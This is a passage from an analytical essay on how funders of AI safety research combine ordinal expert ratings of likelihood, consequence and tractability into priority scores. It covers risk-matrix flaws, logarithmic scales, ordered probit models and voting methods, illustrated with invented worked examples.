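The part in brackets is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the order, and each scale can start at either 0 or 1. The rule does require each extra point to multiply the quantity by the same fixed factor on all three scales. The sign also has to be right, so the sum uses F instead of the original difficulty rating.

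Real ratings are whole numbers, so even on well-designed scales they only approximate these formulas, and items with nearly equal V can change places.

The requirement of equal factors is easy to break. Say that a point of likelihood means three times the chance, as on a scale of 1%, 3%, 9%, 27% and 81%, while a point of consequence means a hundred times the damage, like the middle money bands used by Saeri and colleagues. A point of consequence is then worth log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 points of likelihood. Two more invented problems, equally easy to fix, show what a plain sum does with such scales:

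| | Likelihood | Consequence | Plain sum | Likelihood + 4.2 × consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem G | 4 | 3 | 7 | 16.6 |
| Problem H | 2 | 4 | 6 | 18.8 |

Problem G is nine times as likely as problem H, but problem H would do a hundred times as much damage, so the expected harm of problem H is about eleven times as large. The weighted sum correctly ranks problem H first, but the plain sum ranks problem G first.

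If the aim is to maximize V, the weights should correct only for the size of the steps on each rating scale, because doubling the likelihood and doubling the consequence both double V. An analyst can work out these weights from the anchors, and should not set them by asking which criterion is more important, as people often do.

A single weight can't correct for unequal steps within a scale. On the physical-harm scale used by Saeri and colleagues, for example, level 3 spans a factor of about a hundred and level 4 a factor of ten thousand. The analyst would have to replace each level with the logarithm of a typical value for that level before adding.

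Multiplying the ratings requires a different kind of scale, on which each rating is proportional to the quantity it stands for. A 4 for likelihood, for example, would have to mean exactly twice the chance of a 2. If L is a constant times *p*, C is a constant times *c*, and F is a constant times *s / k*, then L × C × F is a constant times V, and ranking by the product gives the right order.

Scores on a scale of 1 to 10 are rarely proportional to what they measure, since that would make the top of the scale only ten times the bottom. Krisper notes that the severity scale in failure mode and effects analysis runs from annoyances, through the loss of secondary and then primary functions, to failures of safety. It is hard to believe that the worst safety failure is only ten times as bad as the smallest annoyance. The recoding by Gekker and colleagues makes their importance scores more nearly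 proportional, which their formula needs because it involves division.

If the scales are logarithmic, multiplying the ratings favors items with similar ratings. An item rated 3 for likelihood and 3 for consequence gets 9, while an item rated 1 and 5 gets 5. Yet both have the same expected harm if each step represents the same multiple on both scales.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

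Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has a framework that deliberately uses logarithmic scores. It compares problems by importance (also called scale), tractability (also called solvability) and neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, credits the grantmaker Coefficient Giving with creating the framework and says that 80,000 Hours developed the quantitative version with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

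The three criteria come from splitting the good done per extra dollar into three fractions:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first fraction is importance, or how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours measures as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. The third is neglectedness, which is higher when current spending is lower, because the same dollar is then a larger percentage increase. Multiplying the three fractions cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the good done per dollar. For a risk, this is V for a program that doubles current spending, where *p · c* is the importance, *s* is the share of the problem that the doubling would solve, and *k* is what the field spends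 now.

*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes how the organization replaced a qualitative tractability score with the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. A general impression of how solvable a problem is has no units that cancel with those of the other two ratings, and it may already include how crowded the field is.

On every scale, two extra points mean a factor of ten, so the scores can be added. For example:

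| | Importance | Current spending | Solved by doubling it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem J | 12 | $10 million (8 points) | 1% (4 points) | 24 |
| Problem K | 14 | $10 billion (2 points) | 10% (6 points) | 22 |

Problem K is ten times as important as problem J, and doubling the resources spent on it would solve ten times as large a share of it. But the doubling would cost a thousand times as much, so problem J comes out ten times better per dollar. 80,000 Hours would still treat a tenfold difference as a close call. It is reasonably confident that one problem is better than another only when their totals differ by at least four points, a factor of a hundred, because each score is imprecise and adding them increases the uncertainty. It also doesn't believe its largest differences, which imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others.

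The main objection is that the framework gives too much weight to neglectedness. Low spending is a good sign only if early dollars achieve more than later ones. Some research achieves nothing until it can fund a laboratory or a full team, and some problems have little funding because others have correctly concluded that they can't be solved.

80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm and that returns are most likely logarithmic, so each doubling of resources produces roughly the same amount of progress. It accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, and that neglectedness is useful only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. In principle, the tractability score should identify hopeless problems, where doubling the money would solve nothing, but a logarithmic scale has no score for zero. The lowest tractability score listed is 0, which stands for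 0.01%, so a huge, ignored and completely hopeless problem could get 16 for importance, 12 for neglectedness and 0 for tractability. Its total of 28 would put it above both problem J and problem K. Multiplying the actual quantities would correctly give it a total of zero.

Even if returns are logarithmic, the score can overstate the benefit of a grant that is large compared with the field's current spending. If a field spends $100,000 a year, a $10 million grant increases its resources about a hundredfold, or about 6.7 doublings. Multiplying the good done per dollar by the size of the grant would give the progress of 100 doublings, which is about 15 times too high. 80,000 Hours limits this error by assuming that every problem already gets at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

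A funder can leave out neglectedness by asking experts how much progress a fixed sum, such as $10 million, would buy. Experts then have to allow for existing work when they answer, so a separate neglectedness score would count that work twice. O'Brien and colleagues took a similar approach, multiplying importance by tractability to get a "promise" score.

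## How summed and multiplied scores put items in the wrong order

A funder who adds or multiplies ratings can end up paying to prevent the smaller of two threats, even when the experts have rated both correctly. Two invented items, unrelated to the earlier problems A and B, show how this happens. Within ten years, item A has a 60% chance of causing a $5 million loss, and item B has a 5% chance of causing a $5 billion loss.

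Suppose experts rate consequence with the money bands from Saeri and colleagues' scale, where $1 million to $100 million scores 3 and $100 million to $10 billion scores 4. The five bands for likelihood are under 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, and over 50%. The two items being compared are equally hard to fix, so the third rating doesn't affect their order.

| | Likelihood | Consequence | Sum | Product | Expected harm |
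|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 | $3 million |
| Item B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | $250 million |

Item A ranks first whether the scores are summed or multiplied, although the expected harm of item B is about 83 times as large. Item A's two-point lead on likelihood means it is 12 times as likely, while item B's one-point lead on consequence means its consequences are 1,000 times as large. The sum gives item A's lead twice the weight of item B's.

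If the analyst replaces the consequence scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the levels stay in the same order. But item A now has a sum of 9 and a product of 20, while item B has a sum of 11 and a product of 24. Item B moves into first place, though no expert has changed an opinion.

If one item rates at least as high as another on every criterion and higher on at least one, it stays ahead under any numbering that preserves the order of the levels. The choice of numbers can change the order of two items only when each rates higher than the other on some criterion. If the criteria are unrelated and all five levels are equally common, this is true of 32% of pairs with two criteria and 58% with three. Adding a rating for remediation difficulty therefore gives the analyst's choice of numbers more influence over the ranking.

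### How the numbering and the bands affect the order

Most published criticism of scoring concerns risk matrices. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, consequence along the other, and a color, a number or both in each cell. The number is often the sum or product of the two ratings, so much of the criticism also applies to composite scores.

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarizes their work. They found 527 papers in a petroleum-engineering database and kept 30 after removing those from before 2000, those that did not both recommend and demonstrate a matrix, and those that repeated the same example.

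Five of the 30 used descending scores, where 1 is the most serious level, and the rest used ascending scores. When an analyst multiplies scores, the direction of the scale can change the order. For example, on ascending scales, an item rated 3 and 3 has a product of 9 and ranks above an item rated 1 and 5, which has a product of 5. Reversing both five-point scales leaves the first item at 3 and 3 and changes the second to 5 and 1. The products are still 9 and 5, but a low number now means a serious risk, so the second item ranks higher. Sums avoid this problem because reversing both scales turns each sum into 12 minus that sum, which keeps the items in the same order of seriousness.

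Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands. The ranking changed with the width except when the consequence scores were ascending, and a small change in the bands could change the priorities a lot. They point out that there is no scientific method for choosing the bands, and many practitioners use the ones in their company's guidelines.

The review shows how the method can fail, but not how often companies have ranked real risks wrongly. Thomas and colleagues could not calculate how far any of the matrices distorted the underlying quantities, because none of the 30 papers included enough figures. But they also found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions.

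### Unlike risks with the same score

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) uses the term "range compression" for when a wide band gives very different risks the same rating. JPT describes a scale whose top level starts at a loss of $20 million. The Macondo oil-well blowout cost BP roughly $50 billion, and a loss that size would get the same score as a $20 million loss, although it is 2,500 times as large.

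Range compression can also reverse the order of two items. Krisper retells an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One hazard spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating, even though the first happens 840 times as often. The first is rated medium overall because a one-ounce spill has negligible severity, while the ten-pound spill is severe enough to be rated high. But the first hazard spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

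Multiplication can make this worse. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, examined a draft security standard for industrial control systems. The standard multiplies a likelihood rating by an impact rating. Braband proposes that scenarios with similar risks should get the same score, and that scenarios with the same score should have similar risks. He shows, using numerical values of the kind found in standards, that multiplication meets neither requirement. Two scenarios can have the same score even though one risk is almost a thousand times the other.

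Such a gap can arise on a simplified scale where ratings run from 1 to 10 and each point means ten times the likelihood or ten times the damage. An item rated 1 and 8 has a product of 8, and so does an item rated 2 and 4. But the first item's ratings add up to 9 and the second's to 6, a difference of three tenfold steps, so the first risk is 1,000 times as large. Adding the ratings would separate the two items correctly on this scale.

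### Ties and gaps

Three whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can be combined in 125 ways, but there are only 13 possible sums, from 3 to 15. Nineteen of the combinations add up to 9. If 100 items each have one such rating on each of three criteria, there are on average nearly eight items per possible sum. When the funding line falls inside a group of tied items, the funder can't use the score to choose between them.

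Multiplying reduces the number of ties but leaves uneven gaps between scores. Three ratings from 1 to 5 have 30 possible products, and three ratings from 1 to 10 have only 120. On the five-point scales, the highest products are 125, 100, 80 and 75. Lowering one rating from 5 to 4 can therefore reduce an item's score by 25 points at the top of the list, while lowering one from 2 to 1 can reduce it by a single point at the bottom. The larger drop results from the multiplication, so a funder can't use it to judge how far apart the risks are.

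The draft standard in Braband's article shows what ties and gaps can do to a decision. It takes the product of the two five-point ratings, R, and sets the required level of security from the whole-number part of this expression, up to a maximum of 4:

R / 4 − 1/4

The formula raises the requirement from level 3 to level 4 when R reaches 17. No two ratings multiply to 17, 18 or 19, so in practice the change comes between 16 and 20. A scenario rated 2 and 4 has a product of 8 and needs level 1, which protects against casual or accidental violations. A scenario rated 3 and 3 has a product of 9 and needs level 2, which protects against deliberate attacks that use simple means. If each extra point on either scale multiplied the risk by the same factor, the two scenarios would be equally risky.

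Braband also objects to multiplying ordinal ratings at all, and asks what B times C would mean if the levels were letters instead of numbers. He adds that the draft treats a score of 4 as tolerable without justifying it, and that the numbers look more accurate than they are.

### Hidden weights

When ratings are summed with equal weights, the criterion whose ratings vary most has the largest effect on the order. Suppose a list contains only potential catastrophes, so half the items get 4 for consequence and half get 5, while their likelihood ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5. If the two criteria are unrelated, likelihood accounts for 89% of the variance in the sums. The resulting order would be close to a ranking by likelihood alone, even if the funder had asked for both criteria to count equally.

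Raters can cause this effect by avoiding the ends of a scale. According to Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), Thomas and colleagues found that 75% of probability ratings were 2, 3 or 4. An even spread over five levels would put 60% there, so the bunching is moderate. But if experts avoid the ends on one criterion and use the full range on another, the first criterion has less influence on the combined score.

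Explicit weights can be misleading too. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes a US Army matrix that weights likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6, with no explanation for the weights. Wall says the Army multiplies the two weighted ratings. If it did, the weights would not affect the order, because together they would multiply every score by 0.24.

The numbers in the matrix are weighted sums. A highly likely event (4) with marginal consequences (2) scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, and so does an event that almost never happens (1) but would be catastrophic (4). Over their full ranges, the two criteria count almost equally, because moving from the bottom to the top of the scale adds 1.6 points for likelihood and 1.8 for consequence. The Army's weight for consequence is one and a half times its weight for likelihood, but the likelihood scale has five levels and the consequence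 scale only four.

One remedy is to rescale every criterion to the same spread, as Caldwell and colleagues did in their ranking of AI-enabled crimes. This prevents a criterion from losing influence by accident because its ratings are bunched together, but it can also hide real differences. If the harms on a list vary a millionfold in size and only tenfold in likelihood, size should determine most of the order, but rescaling would give likelihood about as much influence.

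### When the most likely harms are the smallest

Scores do worst when likelihood and consequence are negatively correlated, so that more likely harms tend to be less serious. Cox argued that a risk matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains why with only a two-by-two grid.

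Let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high. A hazard that is high on both gets a high rating, a hazard that is high on one gets a medium rating, and a hazard that is low on both gets a low rating. Now suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. Four invented hazards on that line come out as follows:

| | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
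|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard M | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| Hazard N | 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| Hazard Q | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| Hazard R | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Both medium hazards have a smaller risk than both low ones, and the same is true of every medium and low hazard on the line. A funder who picks the higher-rated hazard is therefore wrong whenever the ratings differ, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Replacing the labels with scores of 1 and 2 doesn't help, because the medium hazards would still have the higher sums and products.

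The same grid does much better if frequency and severity are related in other ways. For hazards spread evenly over the possible values, the results for randomly chosen pairs are:

| Relationship | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency equals severity | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The two are unrelated | 57.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% |
| Frequency equals 0.75 minus severity | 0% | 55.6% | 44.4% |

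When frequency and severity are unrelated, this very coarse grid puts about twelve pairs in the right order for every one it reverses. Cox's result requires both a negative correlation and hazards that lie in the wrong place relative to the borders between cells. If frequency and severity add up to 1.25 instead of 0.75, they are still negatively correlated, but the grid correctly orders every pair that it rates differently.

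Cox also says that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A comparison is unambiguous only if every possible hazard in one category is larger than every possible hazard in the other, so many of the remaining comparisons will still be right, but without that guarantee.

Negative correlation is probably common on the lists that funders use. Cox thought it might be common wherever a list mixes rare disasters with frequent minor harms. Vatanpour and colleagues add that risk management produces it by making the most serious hazards rarer. The choice of items may also contribute, since few people would propose a research project on a harm that is both improbable and trivial.

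### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox then worked out what a colored matrix would need in order to avoid the worst reversals. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, explains his three conditions, with red for the highest category and green for the lowest:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
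- Betweenness: a small increase in likelihood and consequence can't take an item from green to red without passing through another color.
- Consistent coloring: risks of equal size get the same color, at least in the red and green categories.

The last condition can't hold for every color because of the grid's shape. If one axis is likelihood and the other is consequence, points with equal expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so the curve must pass through cells that also contain larger and smaller risks.

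A red cell also can't share a side with a green one, because such a curve through the middle of that side would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below. Some green risks would then be larger than some red ones, which would break weak consistency.

Cox proved from the three conditions that every cell in the bottom row and left column must be green, and that no cell in the next row or column can be red. This leaves only one way to color a 3×3 or 4×4 matrix with three colors. JPT reports that most of the 30 oil-industry papers colored their cells inconsistently, and that some red cells contained smaller risks than some yellow ones.

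If a grid has four levels with equally wide bands, the lowest likelihood band runs from 0% to 25%, and the conditions require all of it to be green. A 24% chance of the worst outcome on the scale would therefore get the lowest rating. That makes sense only if the worst outcome is just a few times as bad as a moderate one, as equal bands imply. AI harms vary far more in size, so a list of them needs bands that grow by multiples.

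### A test on blood infections

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's reversals in real data. They needed risks with known frequencies and a negative correlation between frequency and severity, so they chose 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The frequencies came from Canadian data for 1987 to 1996 and, for most of the infections, showed how common the infection was among blood donors. They ranged from less than one in a million for HTLV, a virus that can cause leukemia, to 90% for the common Epstein-Barr virus. Because the range was so wide, the researchers used logarithmic scales with tenfold steps. They judged severity themselves, using criteria from Britain's National Health Service, and gave each severity level a value from 10 to 100,000.

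Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), so the data met Cox's condition. Even so, the matrix put the real infections in the right broad order. Epstein-Barr virus, with a calculated risk of 90, was rated medium, and every infection rated low had a smaller risk. But range compression did appear, since the low category included risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

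To find a reversal, Vatanpour and colleagues had to add four hypothetical infections to their 12 real ones. They generated these from a curve fitted to the real infections, in a range of frequencies where they had no real cases. Two of the four were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50. TT virus, a real infection, was rated low although its calculated risk is higher, at 3, or 10 on the fitted curve. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in these data.

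Their published table also allows a comparison of sums and products. Numbering the severity categories from 1 to 5 and the frequency categories from 1 to 6 gives each infection two scores. The 12 infections form 66 pairs:

| Rule | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 55 | 11 | 0 |
| Product | 49 | 11 | 6 |

Summing the scores produces no ranking errors, despite the strong negative correlation. Multiplying them gives hepatitis B the same score as TT virus, whose calculated risk is 300 times as large. It also ranks hepatitis B above HIV, although the calculated risk of HIV is ten times as large.

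The sum had an advantage here because the researchers assigned the severity values in exact tenfold steps. The comparison shows that adding negatively correlated ratings need not cause reversals when every step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. Because the researchers chose the severity values themselves, it can't show whether their judgments of severity were right.

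### The case for using scores anyway

Defenders of risk matrices accept much of this criticism but say it assumes a use the matrix was never meant for. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that they are meant to give a rough order of priority and start a useful discussion. In his view, a risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. He would not use a matrix alone or use it to decide how to spend money. He also wants precise descriptions of each risk, clear definitions of the levels, and a separate comparison of the costs and benefits of each response.

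This is a good defense of screening, where a funder uses scores only to decide which items to examine more closely. A rule that keeps every sum of 7 or more would keep both items A and B, and a proper estimate would then put item B first. But a screen can also drop the most important item. On the same scales, a 0.05% chance of a $1 trillion loss scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence. The funder would drop it because its sum is 6, although its expected harm of $500 million is twice that of item B. Also keeping every item at the top level of consequence would prevent this.

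Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful if probability and consequence are positively correlated. Items that are high on one criterion then tend to be high on the other, so few pairs would change order if the analyst weighed the criteria differently. But Cox warns that people can't assume a matrix will at least screen out the less serious problems, because negative correlation may be common.

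Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) says that simple linear scoring models can outperform intuition, provided someone has checked their predictions against reality, but that people often use risk scores without checking them. For AI catastrophes, there is no record to check the scores against.

A recent radiotherapy report makes the most careful case for a flawed score. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026), in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, compared three ways to check each patient's treatment plan and how the machine delivers it in proton therapy, which treats tumors with a beam of protons. Experts rated 44 possible failures for severity, occurrence and detectability, first with no checks and then with each method. The researchers multiplied the three ratings to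 get each failure's risk priority number.

Checks based on the machine's log files reduced the total score by 40.3%. Physical measurements reduced it by 34.7%, and an independent dose calculation by 8.5%.

In an appendix to the same report, the researchers accept the usual objections to multiplying ordinal ratings and add that experienced assessors' scores can differ by a factor of ten. They conclude that the score is not a reliable way to set priorities.

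They kept it partly for continuity with established practice in radiotherapy, and partly because they wanted to answer a narrower question. They were comparing three methods on the same list of failures, against the same starting point. For that purpose, they say, the score only has to rise and fall with the underlying risk. They set four conditions:

- Experts must apply the same scoring guide throughout.
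- Comparisons between methods should mainly use the total change from the starting point without checks.
- Conclusions should rest on broad patterns and not on the rank of single failures.
- Readers should treat the uncertainty as approximate unless a fuller statistical analysis supports it.

These conditions reduce the danger but don't remove the problem of spacing. Suppose two failures differ only in how often they occur, with ratings of 10 and 4. One check lowers the 10 to an 8, which cuts the total score by 14%. Another lowers the 4 to a 1, which cuts it by 21% and looks better. But if each extra point means a failure happens twice as often, the first check removes 74% of the risk and the second about 1%. The gap between 40.3% and 34.7% could therefore depend on how the ratings are numbered, although Emert and colleagues say the percentages are not estimates of clinical risk.

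Their defense also gives little support to a funder who wants to rank research areas. The funder needs to know whether one item belongs above another, and in their third condition they warn against drawing that kind of conclusion from single scores. Their approach would suit a different task, such as comparing two packages of safety measures against the same list of AI risks.

### What each repair fixes

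No single change to the method removes all the faults:

| Repair | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings instead of multiplying them | Dependence on the scale's direction, uneven gaps between scores | Range compression, hidden weights, more ties |
| Make every point on every criterion stand for the same factor, then add | Hidden weights from unequal steps, most reversals under negative correlation | Ties, differences within a band |
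| Use more and narrower bands | Some range compression and some ties | Hidden weights |
| Rescale each criterion to the same spread | Loss of influence from bunched ratings | Equal weights that may be wrong |
| Follow Cox's coloring rules | Reversals between the top and bottom categories | Reversals involving the middle category |
| Use scores only for screening | Dependence on small differences in rank | The risk of dropping a rare catastrophe |

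Vatanpour and colleagues describe another fix, used in Alberta, where water suppliers assign numbers to frequency and consequence, multiply them, and use the product to place each risk in the matrix. They say this probably avoids worse-than-random results but depends on the numbers being right. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) goes further and rejects the product of certainty and severity as inconsistent with coherent use of a matrix. It proposes a different framework, which it argues suits any kind of risk management as long as the matrix represents the risks adequately.

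Logarithmic scales are the most useful repair for a funder who wants to keep a summed score, because the funder can then work out how large a lead must be to be reliable. Suppose each point on every criterion means a factor of ten, no item is in an open-ended band, and the experts have chosen the correct bands. With two criteria, a two-point lead guarantees that the higher-scoring item has the larger risk. A one-point lead can be wrong if the higher-scoring item is near the bottom of both its bands and the lower-scoring item is near the top of both. If items are spread evenly within each band on the logarithmic scale, about 4% of one-point leads are wrong.

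With three criteria, the order of two items is certain to be right only when one leads by at least three points, and a one-point lead is wrong about 8% of the time. Two items with equal sums could differ by a factor of almost a thousand. A funder could therefore treat items within a point or two of the funding line as undecided and look at them more closely. The margin would have to be wider if the experts might have chosen the wrong bands, as some of them must have done when they disagree about an item.

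## Combining the ratings of several experts

When several experts rate the same item, the analyst has to combine their ratings into one score. The usual choices are the mean, the median (the middle rating) and the share of experts who chose a certain level or higher. These can rank the same items differently. For example, if all three experts give item T a 3, while item U gets two 2s and a 4, T has the higher mean and median, but U has the larger share of ratings at 4 or higher.

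| | Item T (3, 3, 3) | Item U (2, 2, 4) | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, levels coded 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | T |
| Mean, levels coded 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 9 | 11 | U |
| Median | Level 3 | Level 2 | T |
| Share of experts at level 3 or above | 100% | 33% | T |
| Share of experts at level 4 or above | 0% | 33% | U |

The experts' opinions are the same in every row. The two means differ because the second coding makes each level worth three times the one below, which would be right if each level stood for three times as much harm as the last.

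Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, cites a test used by the mathematician Fred Roberts, who calls a statement about a scale meaningful only if it stays true under every recoding the scale allows. On an ordinal scale, "item T has the higher median" passes this test, but "item T has the higher mean" does not.

The mean is still sometimes the better choice. If each level really does mean three times the harm of the level below, and the funder thinks each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, then the expected harm is the mean of the three amounts, which is larger for item U. A funder who uses the median ignores the one expert who sees a serious danger. But that expert may have misread the anchor, and on such a scale a single mistake has a large effect on the mean. If nineteen experts give an item a 2 and one carelessly gives it a 5, the careless rating contributes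 more than half of the mean.

Medians also produce many ties, since 100 items share only five levels. With an even number of experts, the median can fall between two levels, and averaging them makes the result depend on the spacing between levels again. The analyst can avoid this by always taking the lower level. The share above a threshold depends on the threshold but not on the coding, as the last two rows of the table show.

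The choice also affects whether the analyst should combine the criteria or the experts first. Suppose three experts rate an item's likelihood and consequence as 1 and 5, 5 and 1, and 2 and 2. The median is 2 on each criterion, for a sum of 4, but the experts' individual sums are 6, 6 and 4, with a median of 6. With means and sums, both orders give 5.3. With means and products, combining the experts first gives 7.1 and combining the criteria first gives 4.7. Where every expert has rated every criterion, it is usually better to combine each expert's ratings first, because the likelihood and the consequence then belong to the same scenario.

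### When one mean is safely higher than another

Some comparisons hold under any coding. If S₂ is the share of experts who rate an item 2 or higher, S₃ the share who rate it 3 or higher, and so on, and the levels are worth v₁ to v₅, then

mean = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)S₂ + (v₃ − v₂)S₃ + (v₄ − v₃)S₄ + (v₅ − v₄)S₅

If one item's share of ratings at or above each level is at least as large as another's, and larger for at least one level, it has the higher mean under any coding that gives higher levels higher values. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each item has the larger share at some level, which one has the higher mean depends on the coding. For example, item T has the larger share at level 3 and item U at level 4. Item U has the higher mean if the step from 3 to 4 is more than twice the step from 2 to 3.

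Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, studied a harder version of the problem. People in happiness surveys often choose among a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Each answer covers a range of feelings, so two people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. Likewise, two experts who both rate a problem 4 may have opinions at opposite ends of the range that 4 covers.

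If nothing is known about where opinions lie within each level, dominance in the ratings does not guarantee a higher mean opinion. When both items have the same number of experts, the analyst can sort each item's ratings from lowest to highest and compare them in pairs. The first item is certain to have the higher mean opinion only if each of its ratings is at least one level above its counterpart. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5 pass this test against 2, 3 and 4. On a five-point scale, the test fails if the lower-rated item has a single 5 or the higher-rated item a single 1. Bond and Lang say the conditions for ranking two groups without further assumptions are unlikely ever to hold.

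### The ordered probit model

One way around the difficulty is to assume a shape for the hidden opinions. The ordered probit model does this in three steps:

1. Each expert has an opinion of the item on a continuous scale. Across experts, these opinions follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. Four cut points, c₁ to c₄, divide the scale into five parts.
3. Each expert gives the rating that belongs to the part containing their opinion.

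The chance of a rating of k is then

P(k) = Φ((c_k − μ) / σ) − Φ((c_{k−1} − μ) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The lowest part has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The analyst sees only the ratings, and looks for the means, spreads and cut points that make them most probable. The model estimates the spacing of the cut points, which a simple average assumes is even. The analyst must fix two numbers, usually two of the cut points, to set the zero and the unit of the hidden scale.

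Two more invented items show why the model can disagree with the average rating. The cut points are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

| | Hidden mean (μ) | Spread (σ) | Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item W | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0%, 0%, 2%, 48%, 50% | 4.5 |
| Item Z | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4%, 7%, 12%, 17%, 60% | 4.2 |

On average, experts think more highly of item Z than of item W, but item W has the higher mean rating. Any opinion above the last cut point counts as 5, however far above it is, so the very high opinions of item Z don't raise its mean rating enough to offset the low ones.

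A metric model treats ratings as evenly spaced measurements. According to the slides *Ordinal Models*, Liddell and Kruschke surveyed 68 psychology articles that analyzed ordinal data, and every one had used a metric model. Their paper *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) shows that this can produce differences that don't exist, miss real ones, and put two averages in the wrong order. In one case, a metric model and an ordered probit model ranked two films in opposite orders, and the ordered probit model fitted the ratings much better. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for fitting such models in R, a free statistics program. A funder with only ten ratings per item would still struggle to estimate a separate spread for each item.

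Bond and Lang's objection applies to this model too. The model's ranking of the hidden means is safe from it only if the spreads are exactly equal. Otherwise, an analyst can stretch the hidden scale in a way that keeps all the opinions in the same order but reverses the order of the means. For example, if opinions H follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the mean of e^H is e^(μ + σ²/2). An item with a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 0.5 then has a new mean of 8.4, while one with a mean of 1.8 and a spread of 1.0 has a new mean of 10.0.

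In their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang used transformations of this kind to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. Their tests also consistently rejected the assumption that different groups translate happiness into answers in the same way.

One reply is to compare medians instead of means. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes ranking groups this way, because stretching the scale never changes which of two medians is higher. Ordered probit models assume a bell curve, which has the same median and mean, so their existing estimates don't need to change. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) argues that reading these estimates as medians removes Bond and Lang's reversals. But comparing medians answers a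 question about the typical opinion instead of the average one.

Another reply is to check how much the coding matters in each case. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recommends that analysts routinely report whether their results hold under order-preserving recodings. A funder can easily do this with a ranked list, and any item that crosses the funding line under another reasonable coding deserves a closer look.

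A funder of AI safety research is also in a better position than a happiness researcher, because harm can be measured in dollars or lives. If experts think in orders of magnitude, the hidden scale is the logarithm of harm. The funder wants to know the harm itself, so the transformation from the hidden scale is no longer arbitrary. If two items have the same average on the logarithmic scale, the one on which experts disagree more has the larger expected harm.

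### Methods that use only the order

An analyst can avoid the spacing problem by using only each expert's ranking of the items. In a Borda count, an item gets one point from each expert for every item the expert ranks below it. Suppose three of five experts rank model theft first, fraud second and disinformation third, while the other two rank fraud first, disinformation second and model theft third. Fraud gets 7 points, model theft 6 and disinformation 2.

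Fraud wins even though three of the five experts ranked model theft above it. If the analyst removes disinformation from the list, model theft beats fraud by 3 points to 2. The order of the top two items therefore depends on whether the list includes a third item that no expert ranked first. A survey designer can change this order by accident, for example by splitting one problem into several.

Pairwise majority, which the Marquis de Condorcet studied in the same period, compares the items two at a time. An extra item can't affect the result for any other pair, but the results may not form a ranking:

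| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Model theft | Fraud | Disinformation |
| Expert 2 | Fraud | Disinformation | Model theft |
| Expert 3 | Disinformation | Model theft | Fraud |

Two of the three experts rank model theft above fraud, two rank fraud above disinformation, and two rank disinformation above model theft. Each expert's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A Borda count ties all three items at 3 points.

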